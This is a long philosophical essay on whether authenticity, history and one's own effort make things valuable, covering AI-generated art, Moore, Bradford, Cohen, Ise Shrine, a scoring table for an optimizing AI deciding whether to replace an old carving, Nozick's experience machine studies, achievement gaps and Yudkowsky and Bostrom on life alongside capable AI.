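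Jason Allen won first place among amateur digital artists at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with the image generator Midjourney. The philosopher Anthony Cross, in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, considers the charge that Allen had misrepresented his achievement. Allen had signed the picture "Jason M Allen via Midjourney" and had broken no rules. The judges did not know that he had used AI, but they said that they would have given him the prize anyway, so the accusation of deceit was rather weak. Many people also made a separate complaint, that he hadn't done enough to deserve the prize, and more disclosure would not have answered it.

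### AI work with an honest label

A labelled AI picture has no forger, so only the arguments about lost value can count against it. On Lessing's view, it is as beautiful as it looks. It may lack originality, and Cross discusses the worry that generators trained on existing pictures can only repeat existing styles. But this worry applies only to particular systems, and Cross notes that researchers trained one to seek visual novelty in 2017. If an AI developed a new way of painting that changed later art, Lessing would have trouble calling the result unoriginal.

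Goodman's argument mainly supports having the label. Viewers who knew that a picture came from an early generator could learn to look for extra fingers and garbled lettering. As such errors disappear, viewers have less to learn from comparing AI pictures with human ones, but Goodman's argument doesn't imply that the AI pictures are worse.

Cross asks Dutton's question, what the artist has done, about people who prompt image generators, and finds two ways of working. Some, like Allen, are trying to produce a good picture. He spent hours refining his prompt and then edited the result in other software. Others use the generator to explore how it represents the world, and their pictures record what they found. Sofia Crespo prompted a generator to depict endangered species, including the Taurus gudgeon, a small freshwater fish from Turkey. The result doesn't look like a fish, because the internet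 contains so few pictures of the species. Crespo's achievement is to show how little attention people have paid to these animals, and no painter could have shown it in quite that way. Davies's theory suits her project particularly well, since it identifies the artwork with what she did and treats the picture as a way of appreciating that.

*Growing the Image* (Young and Terrone, 2024) argues that prompting an image generator leaves enough control for a personal style, and compares it to gardening. A gardener cannot fix the exact size and shape of a sunflower, but she can choose the seeds, cut things back and see what grows. Someone using Midjourney likewise keeps revising the prompt after seeing each result. Young and Terrone give the generator itself no credit, just as no one would credit wine for splashing attractively in a photograph.

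These are good defenses of what people do with AI, but they don't cover a picture that an AI produces from a one-line request or from none. The family history that an AI offers to write is closer to such a picture, and the book is hardly the family's achievement, if it is anyone's.

Does such a picture or book have an author at all? Moore (2025), in *The antinomy of artificial art*, identifies a contradiction between three plausible claims, which Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out as follows:

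- AI-generated images can count as artworks.
- All artworks have artists.
- AI-generated images do not have a clear artist.

At least one of these claims must be false. Cross's examples and the comparison with gardening are reasons to reject the claim that there is no clear artist, at least when someone prompts with skill. Vlaad suggests instead that a work can exist without an author, since the person who prompts an AI and selects from its output is more like a curator.

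In *Just Fake! Why Generative AI Art is a Myth* (Blog of the APA, March 2026), Catrin Misselhorn argues that AI-generated images cannot count as artworks because an artwork needs an author who is aesthetically responsible for it. She compares prompting, in most cases, to commissioning a picture, which does not make the customer its author. The AI cannot be the author either, because it cannot be responsible for anything it makes. She accepts that people can make real art with AI as a tool, but she calls what a generator makes by itself "fake art", a counterfeit that lacks art's power to express and communicate.

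"Counterfeit" is a strange word for a picture openly labeled as an AI's work. Misselhorn's conclusion also has narrower implications than it may seem to, because people value many things that are not art, such as sunsets. A hospital that wants a cheerful picture for a corridor could accept her whole argument and still hang the AI's. The argument matters more to people who look to art to learn what someone else wanted to show them.

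Vlaad thinks that the casual images people make with generators are art, but mostly bad art. Part of the argument is that AI pictures have histories too. Another philosopher, Ted Nannicelli, compared our experience of them to that of nature, where he thinks only appearances count. Vlaad replies that the prompt can change what a picture means. An image that seems only shocking may become a joke about extravagant parties once viewers read the prompt. Provenance can therefore enrich an AI picture as well as detract from it.

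Julia Minarik's *Synthetic Disenchantment*, on the Blog of the APA (December 2025), starts with two canvases that look exactly alike, one by a person and one by an AI. She argues that the AI's canvas is less valuable because it is less creative. One of her two explanations is that people can understand and use each other's methods more easily than a machine's. She knows what it is like to take a Polaroid, but nobody can make a picture by removing noise from a random pattern, as image generators do. This explanation seems weak, since most museum visitors could not paint as Vermeer did either and have only a vague idea of how he did it.

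Her other explanation is that making things is part of a shared project in which people find out what is worth making and show it to each other. If machines do the making, people lose some of their say in what their world is like. This is a better argument against relying on AI, because it still applies when AI pictures are honestly labeled or more beautiful. It does not explain what is wrong with forgery, since both Vermeer and his forger, van Meegeren, were human. It also counts much more heavily against replacing most human artists than against any particular AI picture. One AI landscape in a waiting room barely affects the shared project, but little of the project might remain if AI supplied everyone with all the pictures and songs they wanted.

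### An AI with experiences or intentions

Some of these arguments depend on what AI systems now lack. Misselhorn's argument would not apply to an AI that could decide what to express and take responsibility for the decision, although she does not expect one in the foreseeable future. Such an AI would need intentions and some kind of accountability, but it is less clear that it would need feelings. Minarik, however, objects that a machine cannot feel the value of what it pursues. She also says that people may come to value AI creativity if they start to treat AIs as members of the community. Her argument from the shared project would then be much weaker, though people might still mind if AIs did nearly all the creative work.

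An AI with intentions could also be a performer in Dutton's sense, and on Currie's and Davies's theories it could create works of its own. People might still not admire these works much. Dutton reports the philosopher Kendall Walton's remark that if God is as powerful as people suppose, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, because it was "too easy to be impressive". If an AI could paint anything in a second, its paintings would be unimpressive for the same reason, even if it were conscious, and they would become less impressive as it became more capable.

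However, Dutton's own example of a profound achievement makes Walton's remark less decisive. Dutton pictures Schubert's song "Erlkönig" as coming from Schubert's mind on an autumn afternoon, and few listeners would admire it more if it had taken a year. They may be judging how hard it would be for people in general to write such a song, not how hard it was for Schubert. By that standard, an AI's best work could be very impressive, at least until there was a great deal of it.

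Goodman's and Lessing's arguments would hardly change, because whether viewers can learn to see a difference depends on the pictures and the viewers, and whether a style is original depends on what came before it.

Being conscious also would not help an AI supply something that people want from a particular person. Van Meegeren was conscious, and his forgeries were still not Vermeers. Similarly, a family treasures a grandmother's letters because she wrote them. A conscious AI could write to the family, and they might come to treasure its letters too, but as letters from the AI.

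## Whether history alone can make something valuable

A family may treasure a grandmother's letters because she wrote them, but that does not show that the letters themselves are worth more than perfect copies. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958) held a view about what is valuable for its own sake which implies that they are not. Several later philosophers have argued that he was wrong.

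### Moore's isolation test

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore proposed testing whether something is good for its own sake by imagining that it exists "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore thought pleasure by itself failed this test. He found it absurd to prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty.

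If one of the letters existed in isolation, the universe would contain a sheet of paper with ink on it, but no grandmother and no family. A perfect copy in isolation would be an identical sheet in an identical universe, so nothing could make one better than the other. Moore stated the general principle in a 1922 essay, where he wrote that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic nature. The engineer in Elliot's paper relied on much the same principle.

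The test works well for identifying things that matter only as means, since a banknote alone in the universe is plainly worthless. But it can't settle whether history matters, because considering an object in isolation removes its history. People who value the letter because it was their grandmother's will say that the isolated sheet lacks what they cared about.

But Moore also held that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. For example, he thought someone's awareness of a beautiful object is worth far more than the awareness and the object taken separately. A follower of Moore could therefore consider in isolation the whole made up of the grandmother, her act of writing and the surviving letter, and judge that whole to be good. The value would then belong to the whole and not to the letter.

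### The pen and the dress

Korsgaard made a more direct challenge possible by distinguishing final value from intrinsic value. One of her examples is a mink coat, which people may want for its own sake, although nobody would want coats if people did not feel the cold.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept her conclusion but think part of her argument is mistaken. They think she confuses the features that make a thing valuable with whatever makes those features count. They compare this to chess, where a move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but the players' conventions make those positions matter. Similarly, human desires might be the ultimate reason why wild valleys have value, while a valley's wildness is still the feature that gives people a reason to protect it. They add that our actual preferences might confer value on things even in circumstances where we would not have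 had those preferences. By the same reasoning, an AI that made people stop caring about wild valleys would not thereby make the valleys worthless.

Lincoln's pen and Princess Diana's dress are better examples than the coat. Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation with the pen, and its usefulness is long past, but Kagan suggests that "the world is richer for the existence of the pen". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider the objection that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana, and reply that people who idolize her do not simply find it useful for that purpose. Their example of an untouched wilderness is clearer, because people can value a wilderness they could never visit, and so could never use to feel connected to anything.

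These examples show that people value things in this way, but they don't show which relations are worth valuing. Michael Zimmerman, a defender of Moore's approach, asks why a stamp's rarity should make it valuable for its own sake when its usefulness for sending letters does not. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry and leave it for others to answer.

Rarity is a poor explanation of why such objects are valuable. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive. Bradford (2023), in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, points out that if being unique made a violin more valuable, there would be some reason to destroy all but one of them. She thinks there is no such reason, not even one outweighed by the loss of the other violins. An AI that scored a museum's collection partly by how unusual each piece was would make this mistake, and might destroy some pieces to make similar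 ones rarer.

### Facts and feelings as the bearers of value

Zimmerman, like W. D. Ross before him, holds that only facts or states of affairs, never objects, are good for their own sakes. On this view, the existence of an untouched wilderness is good for its own sake, rather than the wilderness itself. Freedom from human contact is an external relation of the wilderness but an internal feature of that state of affairs, so the example is consistent with Moore's principle.

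Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this gets the explanation backwards, because the wilderness's existence is good only if the wilderness itself is valuable. They also ask which state is supposed to be good. It might be good that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist now that it is here, or it might only be bad if someone deliberately destroyed it. Only the first possibility gives anyone a reason to make more such dresses.

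Even if Zimmerman is right, his view does not give a perfect copy the value of the original, because a copy of a dress Diana wore cannot make it true that a dress she wore still exists. The view is convenient, though, because states of affairs are easier to add up and compare than a mixture of objects, people and events. That will appeal to anyone who wants to give an AI a total to maximize.

Tucker (2016), in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, makes a more damaging objection. By Kagan and his allies' own definitions, a thing has final value only if its value does not come from the value of something else. But the pen matters because emancipation was good, and the dress matters because of Diana's life. If she had been a villain, the dress would have a different value. Tucker concludes that both have sentimental value, which exists for particular people because of what they feel. He does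 not think this makes it unimportant, and he agrees that it is not merely instrumental.

Tucker's inference seems too quick, though. How a thing came to matter need not be what it matters for. A woman may love an old friend because he once nursed her through an illness, without loving him for the sake of her recovery. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen themselves say that the dress's value comes from the importance of something else. They call that value final only in the sense that people do not value the dress for what it leads to. So the dispute is partly about what "final" means.

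If the dress has only sentimental value, an AI should look after it for the people who care about it, and could let it rot once nobody cares. If it has final value, the AI would have some reason to keep it even then. Tucker's argument is weaker against the value of natural origin than against the value of relics. He concedes that it doesn't clearly apply to a forest "untouched by human hands", since the forest does not seem to derive its value from anything else.

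### Irreplaceable value

In *Irreplaceable Value* (2024), Bradford imagines that a demon reduces the Sistine Chapel to rubble without hurting anyone. The best architects and artists then build a new chapel with even more impressive art. The total value of the world's art recovers, or even rises, but people still have reason to mourn the old chapel. She wants to explain what the new chapel fails to replace.

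Her explanation starts with properties that nothing can acquire anymore, such as having been painted by Michelangelo. Redness is different, because any wall can still become red. In her account, a thing has irreplaceable value when what makes it good rests on such unobtainable properties.

Every object has such properties, even a dirty coin with its own scratches. To avoid concluding that everything is irreplaceable, Bradford asks how central the property is to explaining why the thing is good. The patina on a nineteenth-century Shaker chair consists partly of grime built up over two centuries of use. If someone replaced that grime with fresh grime that looked the same, the patina would be fake. The dust in a cloud at sunset also has a long history, but different dust would make the sunset just as beautiful.

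Bradford also holds that history makes things valuable indirectly. Being made in the seventeenth century makes a chair an antique, and being an antique is what is good about it. This keeps the list of basic goods short, since "antique" or "the work of great talent" covers many particular histories. But she assumes without argument that these properties are good. An AI could use her account to identify which valuable things it cannot replace, but not which old things are valuable.

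Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, argues that philosophers have tied historical value too closely to irreplaceability. If you value several heirlooms because they belonged to your great-grandmother and you lose one, another may be valuable in the same way. Matthes borrows a similar case about Jimi Hendrix's guitars. A collector who wants any guitar that Hendrix played could swap one for another, but a collector who wants the guitar from Woodstock could not. An object can also be irreplaceable without being valued for its history. People would still value the last umbrella in the world only for keeping off the rain.

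Matthes thinks historical objects matter because they connect people with a past they cannot visit. No other desk can now become the one at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence. But several objects can offer the same connection, so one can sometimes replace another.

If a flood destroyed one of the grandmother's letters, the family might find that the remaining letters gave them all they wanted. A newly printed copy would not do the same, however accurate. An AI should therefore ask what the family values about the letters before it calls any one of them irreplaceable, but it could not count its own copies as acceptable substitutes.

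### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a kind of conservatism that he describes as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could take its place.

Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value it has. Personal valuing depends on the thing's relation to the person who values it. Cohen had kept the same eraser throughout his academic career and would have hated to lose it, even if someone offered him another with the same rounded shape and dingy color. Particular valuing doesn't require such a relation. Cohen thinks that if a painting is good, even one only five minutes old, there is a reason not to destroy it to make a better one from its pigment.

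Particular valuing is a reason to be careful with existing things whatever their origin, so by itself it does not favor authentic ones. Once the AI had rebuilt the valley, Cohen's bias would favor keeping the rebuilt valley over replacing it with a better one. It would also favor keeping a good family history that a machine had written.

Two criticisms suggest that much of our reason to preserve the things in Cohen's examples comes from their history. Matthes points out that if a child steals a bunch of wild flowers you have picked, you can pick an equally beautiful bunch and regret nothing. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo could have recut his *David* into an even more beautiful *Eve*. Most people would want to keep *David*. But if Michelangelo had only just finished the *Eve* and wanted to recut it into something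 better, the case for stopping him would be much weaker. In both cases the statue already exists and is beautiful, but people have admired only *David* for centuries.

A consequentialist, who judges actions by how much value they produce, can use this observation against Cohen. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) explains that the consequentialist can count an old building's history as part of its final value, add any practical benefits, and compare the total with that of the proposed replacement. The old building will often have the higher total. In those cases people are right to keep it, but only because it is the more valuable option, so they need no special bias.

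Sass thinks the consequentialist can explain many of Cohen's cases in this way, but perhaps not all. He imagines a town that might reasonably keep its cathedral rather than build a theme park on the site. If the town had no cathedral, it might reasonably build the theme park rather than a cathedral, even if the new cathedral would acquire the same historical significance by the time the park opened. If both judgments are right, the reason to preserve a thing can be stronger than the reason to create it. Sass suggests that demolishing the cathedral would disrespect a heritage that people already share, while failing to build one would not.

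The consequentialist can reject one of these judgments, and not everyone will share them. Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) offers a less demanding explanation. People become attached to things that form part of their lives, and breaking an attachment hurts, so there is a reason to favor things someone is attached to over things nobody is attached to. This explanation would satisfy many consequentialists. Unlike Sass's appeal to respect, it also implies that the reason to preserve something is weaker if an AI can painlessly loosen people's attachment to it.

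### Ise Shrine and the Nara Document

The examples so far rest on the assumption that an authentic thing is an old object. At Ise Shrine in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main sanctuaries every twenty years on a neighboring plot, following the old design. The custom dates from 690, and the present buildings from 2013. Other craftspeople remake the shrine's sacred treasures at the same time. Worshippers do not treat Ise as a replica, even though the buildings are recent copies if judged by their materials, and the rebuilding is part of what they want to continue.

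International conservation rules once fitted such places badly. The Venice Charter of 1964, which drew mainly on European experience with stone monuments, based restoration on respect for original material. In 1994, heritage experts met in Nara, Japan, and agreed on the Nara Document on Authenticity, which rejects fixed criteria and calls for judging a place within the culture it belongs to. Materials still count as evidence of authenticity, but so do "use and function" and "traditions and techniques".

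History still matters at Ise, but the relevant history belongs to a practice. Suppose an AI offered to treat the timbers so that they would never decay. This would preserve every original beam of the 2013 buildings and remove the need to rebuild in 2033. Or suppose it offered to have robots build a flawless shrine overnight. The design would continue, but no young carpenter would have learned the work from an older one. Either offer could damage what people value at Ise, although the owner of a Shaker chair would welcome a treatment that kept its wood from decaying.

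At the temple of Hōryū-ji, near Nara, restorers have taken great care to keep timbers from some of the oldest wooden buildings in the world, so Ise does not show that practice always matters more than material in Japan. An AI could not infer the right treatment from the country or type of building, and would have to ask the people who maintain each place.

This flexibility is a problem because almost anyone who replaces an old thing can claim to be continuing a tradition. The history of Ise makes it harder to say where continuation ends. Civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for more than a century before people revived it. If the shrine can still be authentic after a break that long, it is unclear how long a break would make it only a reconstruction.

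### Protecting things and maximizing a total

An optimizer chooses whatever action gives the highest score. If value is an amount that objects contain, a good optimizer should replace an object whenever the replacement would contain more. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubt that this is the right response to all value. They follow the philosopher Marcia Baron, who holds that people should maximize some values but honor others by not violating them. On this view, people should protect an untouched wilderness and cherish Diana's dress.

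Suppose a church owns an old carving in a rare wood, and an AI could recut the wood into two new carvings, each slightly more beautiful than the old one. We can arbitrarily score the old carving at 10 points for beauty and each new one at 11.

| What the AI counts | Keep the old carving | Make two new carvings | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty only | 10 | 22 | Replace |
| Beauty, plus 8 for the old carving's history | 18 | 22 | Replace |
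| Beauty and history, plus 6 for keeping what already exists | 24 | 22 | Keep |

An AI that counts only beauty follows Moore's principle and will choose even one new carving over the old one, by 11 points to 10. Adding points for history gives the old carving the relational final value that Kagan and his allies defend. If its history were worth 20 points, it would score 30, which is more than two new carvings (22) but less than three (33). Enough new works will outscore any finite number of points for history, and a capable AI could make a great many. So it is not enough for designers to include history in the score if the AI can keep adding value by making new works.

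The extra points for keeping what exists represent Cohen's bias. They are enough to favor keeping the carving over two replacements, but not over three. This roughly matches Cohen's view that a large enough gain could justify replacing a valuable thing, though he would still want people to regret the loss.

A system that scores only the final collection cannot represent this bias toward existing things. Sass gives an example with made-up weights: 98 for preserving an existing thing, 90 for creating it if it did not exist, and 95 for creating its rival. On these weights, someone who has neither should create the rival, but someone who already has the first should keep it. The available outcomes are the same in both cases, so the score must depend on the starting point as well as the outcome.

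A stricter rule would forbid the AI to destroy the old carving in exchange for any number of new ones, but that rule is hard to defend for everything old. Bradford imagines a demon who will destroy a mediocre painting by Thomas Kinkade unless you live on thin gruel for the rest of your life. She thinks you should let the painting go, even though it is irreplaceable. Few people would want an AI to reason like the English writer Harold Nicolson, whom Matthes quotes as saying that he would save St Mark's in Venice even at the cost of his sons' lives, because "the irreplaceable is more important than the replaceable".

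Protecting some originals can also mean sacrificing another. Suppose the church could sell one old carving to a firm that will recut it, and the money would pay to save two others from rot. An AI that maximizes the number of surviving originals would sell it, while one that honors each carving by refusing to take part in its destruction would not, and would end up with fewer. Baron's distinction makes sense of the second policy but does not show that the church should prefer it.

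Even an AI that only maximizes total value has some reason to be cautious, because it will rarely know how much a thing's history is worth. Suppose it thinks the carving's history is equally likely to be worth 8 points or 20. The average is 14, which brings the old carving's total to 24 and makes it worth keeping over two new ones. Waiting also helps if the AI might learn more about what the carving means to the congregation, because it could still make the new carvings next year if the case for them looked good, but it could never remake the old one.

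## Arguments about living by one's own efforts

The church's carving already has its history, and an AI can only keep the carving or destroy it. The graduate student can still shape her history with her theorem by refusing the AI's proof and continuing to look for her own. Whether she has a good reason to refuse depends partly on whether doing something is worth more than having both the result and the feeling of having done it.

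### Nozick's experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined scientists who could give you any experience you liked, such as making a friend, by stimulating your brain while your body floated in a tank. You would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside you would not know you were in the tank. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. In Elliot's example of John, the wilderness lover, John's captor uses the same machine on him.

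Nozick gave three reasons why people would refuse to plug into the experience machine. First, they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and often they want the experience only because they want to do the thing. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is, in his view, neither brave nor kind. Third, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans can construct.

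Nozick then imagined improved machines, including a "result machine" that produces in the real world any result you would have produced. With this machine, the student would get a real proof of a true theorem, which is much closer to what an AI offers her than the tank is. He said little about the result machine in particular, but what disturbed him most about all these machines was "their living of our lives for us".

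In 1989 he added that connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. If he is right, an AI could not solve the problem by making people stop wanting to do things themselves.

### Testing the machine on people

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, suspected that people refuse the experience machine because they dislike leaving the life they know. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that he reversed the story. He told undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program, then asked whether they would like to unplug. When he told them nothing about their real life, 54 percent chose to unplug. The share was 13 percent when he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

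De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. His groups had only 24 students each, so the 13 percent who chose prison were three people. Unplugging also meant losing everyone they knew, which is a rational reason not to do it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that in the reversed story the machine is the status quo, so any status quo bias favors staying in it. The experiment suggests that the starting point affects people's answers, but it can't show what they would choose without the bias.

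In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 84 percent preferred reality. Others read about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he now has to choose one for good. About 55 percent of these readers said he should choose the machine.

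The share in favor of the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between the two scenarios. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant factors from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and another 12 to giving the stranger a past in both worlds. Only the last change directly targets status quo bias, though choosing for a stranger may also reduce it.

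But Boris would also have had far more fun in the machine, so someone who valued both pleasure and reality could recommend it to him, just as they might recommend it to a person in constant pain. Rowland therefore rewrote the story to make both lives equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose the real life.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that Rowland did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. This seems to have mattered little, because participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The encyclopedia's stronger objection is that if choosing reality requires no sacrifice, anyone with the slightest doubt that pleasure is all that matters should choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

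Part of people's reluctance to live in an experience machine comes from their ties to other people. In a 2018 study, Weijers asked 140 people to imagine being offered a permanent place in one, and 42 percent said that accepting would be best for them. He asked another 101 people to imagine the same offer after all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 percent said that accepting would be best for them.

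An experiment that involved no machine supports a similar conclusion. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino had participants make choices for someone with false beliefs. 42 percent treated that person's welfare as independent of the beliefs, 22 percent treated it as depending only on them, and 29 percent cared about both the truth and the person's beliefs.

Together, these studies undermine the common use of Nozick's experience machine as a decisive argument against hedonism, since large minorities and sometimes majorities prefer the machine. They do not refute the weaker claim that most people think what is actually happening matters, as well as how it feels.

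These experiments reveal little about how much people value doing things themselves, though. The experience machine takes away real friends, true beliefs and real actions together, so people may refuse it to keep any of these. None of the experimenters tested the result machine, which takes away only the doing. The closest test is a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, in which 29 percent of participants would enter the experience machine and 53 percent would take a pill that gave them similar pleasure, but 89 percent would take a pill that improved their own abilities. People may have little objection to artificial help when they still do the thing themselves.

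In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds the example of Second Life, a virtual world where users find meaning. But someone who designs a house in Second Life really has designed it, and the neighbors who admire it are real people. The example counts against the importance of physical reality, but if anything it supports the importance of actually doing things.

### Why achievement might be good in itself

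Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) describes what the student would lose to the result machine. Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes some product. Competence requires a person to understand well enough how their efforts bring the product about, which rules out luck. If the student typed symbols at random and hit on a proof, she would have achieved nothing. Difficulty depends on how much effort something takes, so it varies from person to person.

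Bradford thinks that difficulty is valuable because it exercises the will, and competence because it exercises reason. In her view, using these characteristically human capacities well is good for its own sake, even if the product is worthless. One objection is that an AI could then improve people's lives by making everything harder, perhaps by hiding half the books in the library. Bradford can answer that searching for hidden books takes effort the student could have spent on mathematics. But her view still seems to imply that a needlessly hard route is better in one respect than an easier one, which not everyone will accept.

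Thomas Hurka puts less weight on effort than Bradford does. In "Games and the Good" (2006), he compares achievement with knowledge. When you know something, your mind matches the world, and when you achieve something, you make the world match your goal. He thinks both are better when they have more structure, so a proof in which many small results serve one large plan is a greater achievement than an equally exhausting hour of lifting weights. If an AI did the routine calculations while a student devised the plan, Hurka could say that she kept most of the value, but Bradford's answer would depend on which part was hard.

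Both draw on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts a rule against carrying it there. If a helpful robot dropped the ball in, it would achieve that result but ruin the game.

Suits's book *The Grasshopper* (1978) also describes a utopia in which computers can build every house and already hold every scientific truth. A person who loves research can still decline to look up the answers, as people do with crosswords. But the book ends with a disturbing vision in which the utopians decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living, so they talk themselves into believing that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers, and that long-solved problems need solving again.

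People can prefer things of human origin without deceiving themselves, although if Suits is right, the preference could be a story they tell themselves in order to feel needed. A man can treasure a table because his daughter made it and still know that the factory's table wobbles less. He would be deceiving himself only if he thought hers was the better table to eat at.

### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful, and that AI opens "achievement gaps" in the workplace. They see these as the reverse of responsibility gaps, in which there may be nobody to blame for harm an automated system causes. In an achievement gap, there may be nobody who deserves credit for something valuable the system produces. For example, a radiologist who used to find tumors might now confirm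 the ones an AI has found. Her patients may do better, but she has less to be proud of.

The comparison is a little misleading. If nobody is responsible for a harm, the victim has no one to hold to account. A good result that nobody achieved wrongs no one, and the only people who lose out are those who would have liked to do the work. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but argues that the idea of an achievement gap rests on several conceptual ambiguities.

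Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates a weak claim, that some achievement gaps may appear, from a strong one, that people may on balance have fewer chances to achieve things at work. The radiologist's case makes the weak claim plausible, but the strong claim depends on what she does next. In earlier periods of automation, people often moved to other skilled work, but that is less reassuring if AI can do the new work too. Even then, she could achieve things outside work, as unpaid marathon runners do.

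### A million dollars from an AI

Automation takes over tasks one at a time, but a much more capable AI could determine how a person's whole life turns out while appearing to help only slightly. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a very powerful AI that forecasts you will make $999,750 by your own efforts. Its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250 and leaves. The example leaves open how much of this outcome was your own doing.

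You could say that 99.975 percent of the $1,000,000 came from your own efforts, since the AI contributed only $250. You could also say that your work made no difference to how much you ended up with, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the whole $1,000,000. Yudkowsky favors the second answer, which leads him to compare this AI with one that gives you $1,000,000 outright and leaves the rest to you.

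| What you earn yourself | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives you $1,000,000 outright |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The outright gift is 4,000 times larger than $250, but it interferes less because every dollar you earn adds to what you would otherwise have.

The two answers differ on whether to treat the gift as fixed. If it stays at $250 whatever you do, idleness leaves you with $250, but if it changes with the forecast, idleness leaves you with $1,000,000. Philosophers have a similar dispute about Newcomb's problem, in which a near-perfect predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to turn down a smaller prize beside it. The second view seems right when you are deciding how hard to work, because this AI adjusts its gift to what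 it expects you to do.

Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which the AI gives you the outright million because it has worked out that you will finish with exactly $1,999,750, the total it wants. The gift and your earnings are the same as before, but he thinks you have again lost control of the outcome. This makes the value of your work depend, oddly, on how the AI reached its decision. A commenter on the post proposed more simply that what counts is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. That seems like an improvement, because someone could check it by giving the AI different forecasts, without interpreting its reasoning.

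The example also depends on how high the target is set. The AI that tops people up leaves anyone who can earn three million in full control of their earnings above the first million. A guarantee of food and medical care similarly removes very little from people's control, but a guarantee set just above what each person could manage alone removes almost everything.

An outright gift can also reduce the motivation to work, since a person with a million dollars in the bank may not bother to earn another. Yudkowsky worries separately that people who expect help stop using their own strength, like some heirs with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. The AI could keep people working by pretending that it won't help, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people may want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do.

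His own proposal starts from the law. Courts follow precedent partly so that people can predict the consequences of their actions and plan accordingly. Nature is predictable in a similar way, so engineers can learn how gravity works and design airplanes around it rather than rely on prayer. Perhaps the best gift from an AI, then, would be to give the world better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use, and then stop intervening. For example, it might make everyone's bones heal faster but leave people to decide which mountains to climb.

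Another commenter doubted that the rules people want could be that simple. Unlike the law of gravity, a rule such as "Nobody dies in a stupid accident" takes judgment to apply, and an AI that judges every accident is a meddling god again. Another difficulty is that an AI that can forecast each person's life under every possible set of rules could pick the set that gives each person the life it has chosen for them. To avoid this, it would have to choose rules without aiming at how particular people's lives turn out.

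Yudkowsky does not apply any of this to curing cancer. He writes that if he were working on a cure, he would not care whether he or the AI found it.

### Purposes when machines do everything better

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a future in which AI development has gone well and AI has solved cancer and every other practical problem. This leaves a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose needs human effort.

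In a review of Bostrom's book, Hammerton (2024) explains its distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the end of jobs, and Bostrom thinks people could cope with it by developing a culture of hobbies, nature, art and conversation. Deep redundancy would undermine many of those hobbies too. Tiny robots could keep your body fit while you slept, and an AI could edit new knowledge into your brain, so you would have no practical reason to jog or study.

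*Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, arranges Bostrom's answers about which purposes would survive by how strict people are about what counts as cheating. The least strict could have their brains stimulated into bliss. Few people seem to want this as humanity's future. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives pure pleasure, and only 5.3 percent thought it a good future to aim for.

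People who are stricter about living by their own efforts could read great books, contemplate scientific discoveries or drink tea, none of which a machine can do for them. People who want a chance of failure could play sports or climb Everest. Helicopters already make the climb unnecessary, but climbers don't mind because they know flying up would be cheating.

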